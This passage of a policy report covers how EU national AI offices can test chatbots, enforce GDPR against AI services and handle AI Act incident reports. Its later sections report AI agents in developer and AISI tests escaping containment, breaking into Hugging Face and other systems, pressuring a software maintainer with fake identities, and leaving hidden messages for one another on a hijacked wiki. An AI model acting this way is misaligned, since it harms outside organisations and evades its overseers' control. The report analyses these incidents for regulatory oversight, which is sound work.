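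These lessons are a reason to have people who know the language and the country write the questions. A translated question about "social security" may refer to a pension in one country and to all welfare benefits in another. It is better for each country to write its own questions on agreed subjects, such as pensions or residence permits, and to use the same scoring categories.

France took part in both the language exercise and a later one on AI agents. Its evaluation institute, INESIA, brings together existing public bodies, including the national cybersecurity agency and the national metrology laboratory. A country that cannot afford a new institute could pool expertise in a similar way.

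### How many questions are enough

A test covers only a sample of the questions that people might ask, so its error rate is an estimate. For independent answers, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here, p is the share of wrong answers and n is the number of answers. If 14% of 500 answers are wrong, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 500), or about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 11% and 17%.

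The formula assumes that each answer adds new information. Answers to a repeated question add less, because a chatbot that gets a deadline wrong once will often get it wrong again. Statisticians measure how similar these answers are with a correlation between 0 (answers to the same question vary as much as answers to different questions) and 1 (every repeat gives the same result). To find the effective sample size, they divide the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of times the tester asks each question and r is the correlation.

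Suppose an office asks 50 questions ten times each and the correlation is 0.5. The divisor is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 500 answers are worth about 91 independent ones. The margin rises to about 7 points, and the true rate could be anywhere from 7% to 21%. The table compares this design with three others, using the same 14% error rate and correlation:

| Design | Answers | Effective sample | Margin |
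|---|---|---|---|
| 500 questions, once each | 500 | 500 | 3 points |
| 100 questions, five times each | 500 | 167 | 5 points |
| 50 questions, ten times each | 500 | 91 | 7 points |
| 50 questions, twenty times each | 1,000 | 95 | 7 points |

Doubling the number of repeats in the last row barely improves the estimate, so an office with limited time should write more questions instead. Repeats are still useful for showing whether a particular mistake occurs every time or only occasionally.

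The margins of error also limit comparisons between models. De la Fuente and colleagues asked each model 150 ordinary questions in English. GPT-5.5 gave complete and accurate answers to 89% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 84%. Each figure has a margin of 5 to 6 points, so this is weak evidence that GPT-5.5 is better. Meta's Muse Spark scored 61%, which is too far below GPT-5.5 to be chance, although the researchers had to test Muse Spark by hand through its public chatbot. The announcement by Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner does not give the size of the October sample, so readers cannot calculate a margin for the 13.9% figure.

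A test without any failures can also mislead. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 1% of cases, the chance that it gives none in 300 independent trials is 0.99^300, or about 5%. An office that sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. A chatbot that answers 100,000 medical questions a month could still give up to about 1,000 dangerous answers in that time.

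### Scoring errors and changing models

Adding questions to a test does not correct for an inaccurate scorer. Suppose a model gets 70 of 500 answers wrong, and an AI scorer misses 10% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones. The scorer will miss 7 wrong answers and mark about 22 right answers as wrong, so the published error rate will be 17% instead of 14%.

Human checks can reveal such errors if the sample is large enough. De la Fuente and colleagues had an AI model score all 600 answers to their leading questions. Analysts checked 5% of them and judged the scoring to be between 92% and 100% accurate, but that was only about 30 answers, too few to establish a precise accuracy rate. An office with a few hundred answers can have people score all of them, with a second person independently scoring a fifth.

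The results also go out of date. After the American test, Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections, and Anthropic said it had recently changed Claude's default instructions for requests for voting advice. The October error rates may no longer apply to either chatbot.

Repeated testing can track such changes. According to Fortune (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day in 2024 and collected more than 16 million answers. A national office could repeat a much smaller set each month but should not read too much into small changes. If the error rate falls from 14% to 10% between two tests of 500 independent answers each, the difference is about as large as its margin of error.

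### Tests with the safeguards removed

AISI does work that few national offices could copy. It has developers switch off their misuse filters to learn what a model could do for a skilled attacker. Its cybersecurity tests use an AI agent, a model that can carry out a long task on its own. The agent tries to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. The results show what the model can do, rather than what an ordinary customer would experience.

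The tests can harm outsiders. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which agents had internet access to download tools. The institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

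AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. AISI had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked, so it learned of the behaviour through general security monitoring. Faulty instructions in some runs had also made the task appear impossible by the intended route. AISI now plans to restrict internet access, monitor tests in real time and check beforehand that each task has a permitted solution.

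The ten runs do not show that agents misbehave 8% of the time, because Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions and some agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online. The runs were therefore not independent, and the usual margin of error would be meaningless.

A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. When AISI reported on the July incident, it was not yet certain how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test scenario, so it is unclear whether the agent would act the same way outside a test. This matters less for questions about benefit deadlines, since a chatbot is unlikely to answer an ordinary question differently when an official asks it.

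The EU's own AI Office has some experience with agent tests. It was one of three members of the international network that ran the cybersecurity part of a joint exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The exercise also covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). A member state that wants to learn these methods would do better to send an expert to such an exercise than to start its own programme.

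### Which tests a national office should run

| Question | Access needed | Who should test |
|---|---|---|
| Does a chatbot give correct information about local law and public services? | Public interface | National office |
| Are its answers worse in the national language than in English? | Public or developer interface | National office, with other countries |
| Does a recruitment tool rank women lower than equally qualified men? | The tool, its instructions and its logs | National authority, with the equality body |
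| Does a fault in a local product come from the model? | The product's records and the developer interface | National office, with outside experts if necessary |
| Could the model help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack? | Safeguards removed | AI Office or a specialised institute |
| Does the model have dangerous behaviour that questioning misses? | Model internals | AI Office or a specialised institute |

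A first test could cover six public services, such as pensions, taxes and residence permits. Each service would supply 50 real questions from its help desk, with the official answers. With 300 questions, an error rate of 14% would have a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. If the office tested four chatbots and each answer took three minutes to score, scoring would take 60 hours, or about eight working days for one person. Having a second person score a fifth of the answers would add 12 hours.

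The office should record the date, the settings, the full answer, any links and, if the chatbot displays it, the model version. It can then report serious mistakes to the developer, warn the public and tell local companies which subjects the model handles badly. A wrong answer about a pension does not by itself break the AI Act, so most results will not justify a reasoned request to the AI Office. They could support one if they reveal a possible breach, such as a chatbot not telling users they are talking to a machine.

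The Dutch and American tests are strong evidence that a small team can find important faults without special access. There is less evidence that publishing the results improves chatbots. Microsoft and Anthropic reported changes around the time of the American test, but they may have planned them for the election anyway. A national office has little reason to run agent tests with the safeguards removed, since even a specialised institute failed to notice for three days that its agents were targeting real people.

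## Records of national action against AI services

The Dutch data protection authority's voting test ended in a public warning. Since 2023, authorities in Italy and Ireland have gone further by making companies suspend or change AI services that millions of people use. They relied mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data. It covers AI services because developers train models on text about people and users type personal details into chatbots. These cases began well before anyone could enforce the AI Act, so they are the longest record of what a national authority can get from a large developer.

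### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023, a technical fault caused a data breach at ChatGPT. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, learned of it from press reports and opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). On 30 March, the Garante's president imposed an immediate temporary limit on OpenAI's use of Italian users' data (Chiara, 2025), and ChatGPT went offline in Italy.

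Before it had finished investigating, the Garante offered in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) to reconsider the ban if OpenAI took specific steps. These covered a public notice about the use of personal data, the rights of users and non-users, and the legal basis for using the data. OpenAI had until 30 April, according to the Garante's press release *ChatGPT* (2023).

ChatGPT was back in Italy by the end of that month. OpenAI had promised to make its privacy policy and opt-out form easier to find, and to add a form that let EU citizens refuse the use of their data for training, according to IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy*. It also introduced an age check. The new form was open to people throughout the EU, so Italy's order also changed the service in the other 26 member states.

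The penalty took much longer. The Garante sent OpenAI two sets of questions in 2023, and OpenAI answered each after about six weeks. Formal proceedings followed in January 2024. In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. It found that OpenAI had not:

- notified it of the breach;
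- identified a legal basis for training its models before it began;
- explained its use of data properly;
- checked users' ages when the service launched;
- run the information campaign that the Garante had ordered in 2023.

OpenAI challenged the decision in court, and in March 2025 the judge suspended the fine on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount. A year later, almost exactly three years after the breach, Rome's court of first instance annulled the whole decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

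#### Why the fine fell

The court held that the Garante was the wrong authority to punish OpenAI, and did not decide whether the company had broken the rules. When a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" normally puts the authority in the country of the company's main or only EU establishment in charge. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, so each national authority could act on its own territory. On 15 February 2024, less than three weeks after the Garante had opened proceedings, the Irish authority formally recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as the company's EU establishment.

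Aware of the problem, the Garante sent Ireland its file on the infringements it considered ongoing and kept those it considered finished. The Tribunale di Roma found no legal basis for this split. It relied on a 2019 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. The court read this opinion to mean that a change of establishment moves a case to the new authority at any time before the final decision. It added that the Garante's approach would force judges to examine the infringements before deciding which authority was competent.

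*Establish, Then Escape?*, a commentary by legal scholars, disputes this. It argues that the Irish authority's competence comes from OpenAI's Irish establishment, so the authority probably cannot punish conduct that ended before the establishment existed. If that is right, nobody can now penalise what OpenAI did at launch. The court's rule is simple to apply, but it lets a company remove a case from a national authority by opening an office elsewhere. The scholars suggest the Court of Justice may have to settle the point.

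*Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (ADVANT Nctm, 2026) describes the annulment as a procedural defeat with the practical effect of a defeat on the merits. That is true of the fine, but the judgment did not affect the 2023 emergency order, which had produced the changes to ChatGPT, because OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision.

### Italy and DeepSeek

In January 2025, the Garante asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data its chatbot collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante banned the company from processing Italian users' data two days after its first questions. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that the ban was still in force in March 2026 and describes DeepSeek as effectively excluded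 from the Italian market.

The Garante acted against DeepSeek even faster than it had against OpenAI, but it removed the service without getting the answers it had asked for. DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, whereas OpenAI had a large business in Europe to protect and a list of conditions it could meet.

DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its models, so an Italian company can run one on its own servers and build a product on it without sending any data to DeepSeek. The ban does not cover that product because it applies only to DeepSeek's own use of data. The company has its own duties under the GDPR, and the national AI authority supervises the product under the AI Act.

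About a dozen European authorities are investigating DeepSeek in parallel, with no lead authority because the company has no EU establishment. Critics of the Rome judgment point out that all these cases could fail if DeepSeek opened an EU office shortly before the first fine.

### Ireland, X and Meta

Many of the largest technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so Ireland's Data Protection Commission is their lead supervisor under the GDPR. It does much of its work on AI before a product reaches the market. Its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the authority discusses a planned product with the company and tries to influence its design.

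Meta wanted to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. In June 2024, it agreed to pause the plan in the EU after intensive talks with the Irish data protection authority. The authority used the pause to ask the European Data Protection Board for an opinion on AI training, which the Board adopted that December. When Meta went ahead in May 2025, it had improved its notices to users, made it easier to object, and added technical measures to remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output. The authority had delayed the training by almost a year without imposing a fine, but people who did not want Meta to use their posts still had to object.

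In August 2024, the authority made an urgent application to the Irish High Court to stop X from using EU users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. X agreed to suspend the practice permanently, and the case ended in September. According to the Cross-Border Data Forum, no lead authority had used such powers over AI before. Because the parties settled, the judge did not have to rule on whether the training was lawful.

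The settlement didn't end the dispute over X's training data. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists a new formal inquiry into X's use of European users' data to train AI. None of the four inquiries the authority concluded in 2025 was about model training. In November 2026, the authority asked X to stop training models on information about other people that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered. X confirmed that it had suspended this use, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

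A wider result followed on 4 December. Several companies had planned to train models on private messages that AI agents would read on a user's behalf. The other people in those conversations would probably not have known. After some weeks of talks, the companies promised not to do so, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026). The authority did not name the companies, so outsiders can't check which products the promise covers and have to rely on the authority to do so.

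### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress women and children. LexisNexis (2026) reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated that Grok produced three million sexualised images within days. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the same organisation's estimate that at least 23,000 of them showed child sexual abuse.

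After complaints about deepfakes, the Garante investigated services that imitate people's voices or images. It then issued a formal warning that named Grok, ChatGPT and the undressing app Clothoff (Garante, 2026). The warning was addressed to users of such services, so it did not oblige X to change anything. French prosecutors treated the matter as a possible crime. By March 2026, they suspected that the controversy had served to raise X's market value, according to a report in *Le Monde* that Vergnolle cites.

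The central case went to the European Commission. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission alone supervises how very large platforms deal with systemic risks, the risks that a service creates for society as a whole. It opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026, within weeks of the first reports. According to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), it is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X submitted a special risk report before adding it.

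Some of the evidence was already public because the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish their yearly risk assessments. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports assessed Grok. One of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". A researcher could not have discovered that Grok was missing if the reports had gone only to the Commission.

In early December, more than ten months after the investigation opened, Vergnolle said its outcome was still undecided. She also asked whether Europe needed new rules or better enforcement of the existing ones.

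The AI Act's ban on systems that make sexualised deepfakes took effect on 2 December 2026. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). That day, the Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps off their platforms, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026). A day later, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites were still accessible in the EU, according to *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026).

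One day is too short to call the ban a failure, but the websites will be an early test for national authorities. The AI Office supervises Grok, while national authorities supervise independent undressing apps that run on another company's model.

### Which powers worked quickly

| Case and trigger | Legal route | What the authority learned | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023: data breach | Emergency order under the GDPR | OpenAI's written answers | 10 days to the order, under six weeks to the changes | New notice, opt-out form and age check |
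| ChatGPT in Italy, 2024: same breach | Fine under the GDPR | OpenAI's further answers and defence | 19 months to the fine | €15 million fine, annulled in 2026 |
| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025: doubts about its data use | Emergency order under the GDPR | Little, as the company denied that EU law applied | 2 days | Ban, still in force in March 2026 |
| Meta in Ireland, 2024: plan to train on public posts | Talks with the lead authority | The training plan, before it went ahead | 11-month pause | Better notices, easier objection, technical safeguards |
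| X in Ireland, 2024: training on public posts | Urgent court application | Not public | About a month | Permanent suspension by agreement |
| Several companies in Ireland, 2026: plan to train on private messages | Talks with the lead authority | The companies' plans | Weeks | Promises not to do it |
| Grok images, 2026: sexualised pictures of real people | Commission investigation under the Digital Services Act | Public risk reports that left out Grok | More than 10 months | Undecided in early December 2026 |

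Temporary measures and direct talks produced results within days or weeks, while formal penalties took years or have not yet been imposed. This is partly because an authority needs less proof to halt an activity temporarily than to punish it. A company also has more reason to cooperate while its service is offline or its launch is on hold. Once the service is running again, the company can contest a fine for years.

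The companies mostly changed what they told users and which data they used for training, both of which data protection law covers. None of the authorities made a developer publish test results or a detailed list of its training data, and a national AI office shouldn't expect data protection cases to produce either.

In two cases, important powers lay with authorities outside the country concerned. Italy's power to fine OpenAI passed to Ireland, and the Commission was responsible from the start for the most important questions about Grok's images.

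### Two readings of the record

Supporters of national action can point to changes that no other body had obtained. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT without an age check or an adequate privacy notice, and it added both within weeks of the Italian ban. The changes closely matched what the Garante had asked for and met its deadline, so the ban very probably caused them. The Cross-Border Data Forum's article also credits the wider investigations with helping to persuade OpenAI and other developers to open offices in Europe. That is plausible but harder to show, since a company with many European customers has other reasons to open an office there.

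The same article also argues for the opposite reading. Authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations into ChatGPT in 2023, and the European Data Protection Board set up a task force. By March 2026, Italy's fine was still the only final decision on the launch period, and a court had just annulled it. After the Italian fine, a representative of another authority had announced that its decision was ready, but it never appeared. People in different countries therefore got different protection from the same product. Promises and settlements also set no precedent, so later developers cannot learn from them what the law requires.

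National authorities have been good at interrupting AI services and negotiating the conditions for their return, but poor at securing penalties that last. An office that wants a product changed should therefore put most of its effort into the first few weeks of a case rather than rely on a fine to force the change.

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often national action works. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that the Irish authority dealt with about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. Only a handful became news. If another authority wrote to a developer and never got a reply, the public would probably not know. Italy is also a large market and Ireland hosts the companies' headquarters, so Malta or Latvia might not get the same response to the same letter. These cases also rest on older laws, so they can't show how a national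 decision under the AI Act would fare in court.

### A protocol on who leads

The Grok case involved data protection, platform and criminal law before the AI Act's new ban applied. A victim who complains to one authority has no reason to know which of the others is responsible. The cases are a reason for the national AI office and the data protection, consumer and platform authorities to agree in a written protocol on who leads.

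Ireland already has parts of such an arrangement. Its data protection authority belongs to a Digital Regulators Group with the media, communications and consumer regulators. The group published a short guide to its members' responsibilities in 2025, and late that year the data protection authority and the media regulator signed a cooperation agreement.

The protocol could begin with a table like this one:

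| Problem | Who leads in the country | Who may take over |
|---|---|---|
| A developer trains a model on personal data without a legal basis | Data protection authority | Lead authority in the country of the company's EU establishment |
| An app makes intimate images of people without their consent | AI Act authority | AI Office, if the provider's group also made the model |
| A company falsely advertises its chatbot as medically approved | Consumer authority | The EU's network of consumer authorities, if many countries have the same problem |
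| A very large platform spreads sexualised deepfakes | Platform authority | European Commission |

Several authorities will often be involved in the same case. For example, the AI Act authority would order the provider of an undressing app to withdraw it, while the data protection authority would deal with the victims' photographs and the platform authority would deal with advertisements for the app. If the images showed children, the police would have to be involved from the first day. The protocol should name one official to keep the whole file and tell the complainant what is happening.

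The authorities should check the company's EU establishment and ownership when they open a case, and again before every binding decision, to confirm which authority is competent. The Italian fine might still have failed in court with these checks, because the Garante had considered the question and the court disagreed with its answer. If authorities have serious doubts, agreeing on the handover in writing with the other authority is safer than defending the decision in court two years later.

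The AI Act could produce a similar dispute. If a national authority is investigating a local firm's chatbot and the developer of the chatbot's underlying model buys the firm, the AI Office takes over supervision of the chatbot. The national authority should then offer the AI Office its evidence at once and ask in writing who will deal with any infringements from before the sale.

**Acting in an emergency.** The protocol should state who can act within days. Article 66 of the GDPR lets a data protection authority take urgent temporary measures on its own territory for up to three months, even when another country's authority leads the case. The Rome court mentioned this power as an exception to the one-stop-shop. While the data protection authority prepares the order, the AI office can supply test results, such as a record of how often a chatbot produces a prohibited image.

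**Sharing questions and evidence.** Before an authority writes to a developer, it should check whether another authority has already asked the same question. The AI office's shared desk for model questions could keep a list of letters, deadlines and replies. The protocol between the authorities must also specify which documents they may share, since each law has its own confidentiality rules. The authorities can normally sign it without new legislation, but if national law prevents them from sharing case files, the government should correct that in the bill that implements the AI Act.

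## Incident reports, complaints and the first AI Act inquiries

Italy's data protection authority learned of the ChatGPT breach from the press, but the AI Act requires some companies to report serious failures themselves. The first real test of that duty came in the summer of 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organisations' computer systems.

### Who has to report, and how fast

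Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The Act does not explain when that is appropriate, so a national office cannot count on getting a copy. Nor does it set a number of days, only that the report must come without undue delay. The Code of Practice gives its signatories deadlines by type of harm, and most match those that Article 73 sets for high-risk systems:

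| Harm | Models with systemic risk (Code of Practice) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, of its model's part in it, so a developer that has not noticed what its model did has not missed the deadline.

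Reports under Article 73 go to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident happened. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately. The European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidance that these reports should help authorities spot harmful patterns early. The guidance does not cover models with systemic risk, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*. National offices will receive few Article 73 reports before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

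If the AI Office supervises the high-risk system, the report goes to the AI Office under Article 75(1a), and the Office passes it on to the provider's host country. A country where the system harmed someone but the provider has no base may have to ask for the report.

The Act's definition of a serious incident covers all the harms in the table except cybersecurity breaches. The Commission has clarified that it counts these too, but its guidance is not binding (Fischer and Presta, 2026, *AI Goes Off Script*). Near misses "appear nowhere in the AI Act" (Hennis, 2026, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*), though the Code tells signatories to consider them when they reassess their own risks. If an agent gets into a hospital's network and leaves without damaging anything, the developer could argue that it has nothing to report.

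### Complaints and tip-offs

People outside the company can also alert a regulator. Anyone who believes that an AI system breaks the Act can complain to a national market surveillance authority. In August 2026, the AI Office opened three channels of its own, which the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes:

| Channel | Who can use it | What they can report |
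|---|---|---|
| Complaint Tool | Any person or company | Infringements by providers of AI systems that the AI Office supervises |
| Whistleblower Tool | People who work with providers of systems or models | Possible violations of the Act |
| Downstream-provider channel | Companies that build systems on another company's model | Infringements by the model's provider |

The AI Office treats what it receives as confidential, so a citizen's complaint to it about ChatGPT may never appear in the national office's log. The national office can use its own complaint page to ask people to send it a copy of any complaint they make to the AI Office.

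None of the three channels quite suits a company that an AI agent has hacked. The company may have no contract with the developer and no insider there, and an agent in an internal test may not count as a system on the market. The company may not know which developer is responsible. It is more likely to call the police or an authority in its own country.

### The summer of 2026

According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an internal OpenAI team saw in late May that models under test had reached the open internet. After a second alert on 27 June, on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. In July, the models, running as agents, entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

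Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had informed the police, but it did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI also notified the AI Office.

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six problematic runs in three incidents, the earliest in April. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

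In early September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had also taken over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers, in the spring. The agents left about 18,000 messages there for one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Two days later, a Commission spokesperson said, "We have indeed received an incident report" (The Star, *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site*, 2026). He did not say when it had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay.

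Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, contradicts this, stating that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident. The spokesperson's on-the-record statement is the better evidence, though the Commission may not have regarded OpenAI's document as a formal notification. The Commission did confirm to Euractiv that it had no formal report on another case, in which outside researchers found that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

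Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. According to a Euronews report summarised in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal information requests. A formal request puts more pressure on a company because the Commission can fine it for an incomplete or misleading answer. In the October requests, the AI Office asked for more detail on the breaches and asked whether they had affected any EU-based organisation.

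On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had only sent information requests and was "currently assessing the replies" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced any formal proceedings.

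### Does the Act cover a failed test?

Any formal case will have to address the Act's research exemption. Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development of a model before its provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models that a developer uses only for such work before release.

Küsters concludes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules because the test was internal and the model unreleased. OpenAI attributes much of the activity to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". A practical argument for the exemption is that developers find dangerous behaviour by testing for it, and they might test less if every failure could lead to a fine.

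The strongest argument against exempting the incident as pre-release work is that it also involved a second model. OpenAI's report identifies this model as GPT-5.6 Sol, which DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* describes as a released product available in Europe. The exemption does not obviously cover a model that customers can already buy. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

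The wording of the Act offers further arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Providers may also have to notify the Commission of a very large model while they are still training it. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but this argument is weaker because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI did not plan for its agents to leave.

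A duty to report therefore seems likely for the Hugging Face breach, because it involved GPT-5.6 Sol, but doubtful for an incident that involves only unreleased models. The Commission may have a better case under the duty to assess risks. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The companies can answer that an exemption for "any" research activity also covers poor risk assessment. They may also argue that the breaches happened before the Commission had the power to fine them.

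Even if the Act applies, the harm may not be serious enough to require a report. The Hugging Face breach caused no deaths and no failure of critical infrastructure. The wiki was dormant, and nobody has shown measurable damage to it. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach anyway. The Code makes reporting easier because its signatories agree that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", as Hennis notes.

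Küsters wants the Commission to clarify how developers should report incidents in pre-release tests, and points out that independent aviation investigators cover test flights as well as certified ones. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, recommends that reporting rules cover training, testing and near misses. It also recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, which the EU rules do not require.

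The exemption removes only the duties under the AI Act, so a national office does not have to wait for an answer. Breaking into a computer system can still be a crime under national law, and the GDPR may also apply if the agents reached personal data.

### What a national office could have known

Suppose Hugging Face had been a company in a small member state. The country's AI office could have learned the following:

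| Date in 2026 | Event | What the national office could have known |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | OpenAI's team notices the first escape | Nothing, because only OpenAI knew |
| 27 June | OpenAI's staff let the test continue | Nothing |
| Before 16 July | The company detects the intrusion | That an AI agent was probably responsible, if the company called |
| 16 July | The company announces the attack | The same, from the news or the police |
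| 21 July | OpenAI names its models | Which developer to write to |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report | That there had been warnings since May |
| October | The AI Office sends its requests | That an inquiry was under way, from the press or the AI Office |

No national arrangement would have prevented the breach, since the early warnings never left OpenAI. The office would have gained a few days in July, and only if the victim had known whom to call. It could have used that time to make sure the company kept its records and to warn the AI Office that an unidentified agent was active.

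It could also have shown whether the breaches had affected an organisation in the EU, which the Commission was still asking the developers in October. A national office is well placed to find out, because it can telephone the affected companies.

The wiki case would have been harder. The site was dormant, so perhaps nobody was there to notice and complain, and outside researchers found the messages long after the agents had written them. An office could find some cases like this in public sources. The OECD runs a free incident monitor, and its entry *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) summarises the July breach. Software writes the summaries, so an official should treat each entry as a lead and check its sources.

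Sometimes a developer learns of an incident before the government it affects. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited a month before it told the government, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Most of the delay was OpenAI's fault, but a government can make sure that such an email reaches the right person the same day.

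### From a phone call to the AI Office

Suppose a web-hosting company in a small member state calls the national AI office to report that an intruder got into its servers over the weekend and copied customer files. The intruder worked far faster than a person could, so the company suspects an AI agent, but it doesn't know whose.

The official who takes the call first asks whether the intrusion is still going on. If it is, the company needs the national cybersecurity team, and the AI office's questions can wait. The official also reminds the company of its reporting deadlines. If the files contain personal data, the company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority. Under the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, many digital companies must send the cybersecurity authorities a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

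Next, the official asks the company to keep its logs, the automatic records of what happened on its servers, and to write down when it noticed each event. The AI office does not need passwords or a description of the security hole. Those should go only to the cybersecurity team. By Monday evening, the official has sent the AI Office a half-page notice through the single point of contact. It gives the time, the type of harm and the fact that the developer is unknown.

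On Wednesday, with the company's permission, the cybersecurity team sends the main developers the times of the intrusion and the internet addresses it came from, and asks whether they match a test the developers ran. On Thursday, one developer confirms that the agent was its own. If that developer has signed the Code and its model carries systemic risk, it has until the following Tuesday to report to the AI Office, because the deadline for a cybersecurity breach is five days.

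The national office asks the AI Office that Tuesday whether the developer's report has arrived. The national office may not be allowed to read the report, but it can send the AI Office the victim's account for comparison. If the report mentions one server and the hosting company's logs show six, the AI Office can ask the developer to explain the difference.

The national office chooses the legal route last. It can make a reasoned request under Article 75(2a) if the agent belonged to a product that the AI Office supervises. For a model in an internal test, it could ask the Commission to use its powers under Article 88(2), but only if the national office's own work requires this. An office without a case of its own can still send the file for information and copy it to the scientific panel.

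The file should also include a request that the AI Office make sure the developer keeps its records of the test. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting based on public data misses useful material such as an agent's written reasoning and browser history. In this case, only the developer has that material. GovAI wants rules on what developers must preserve.

### One intake desk

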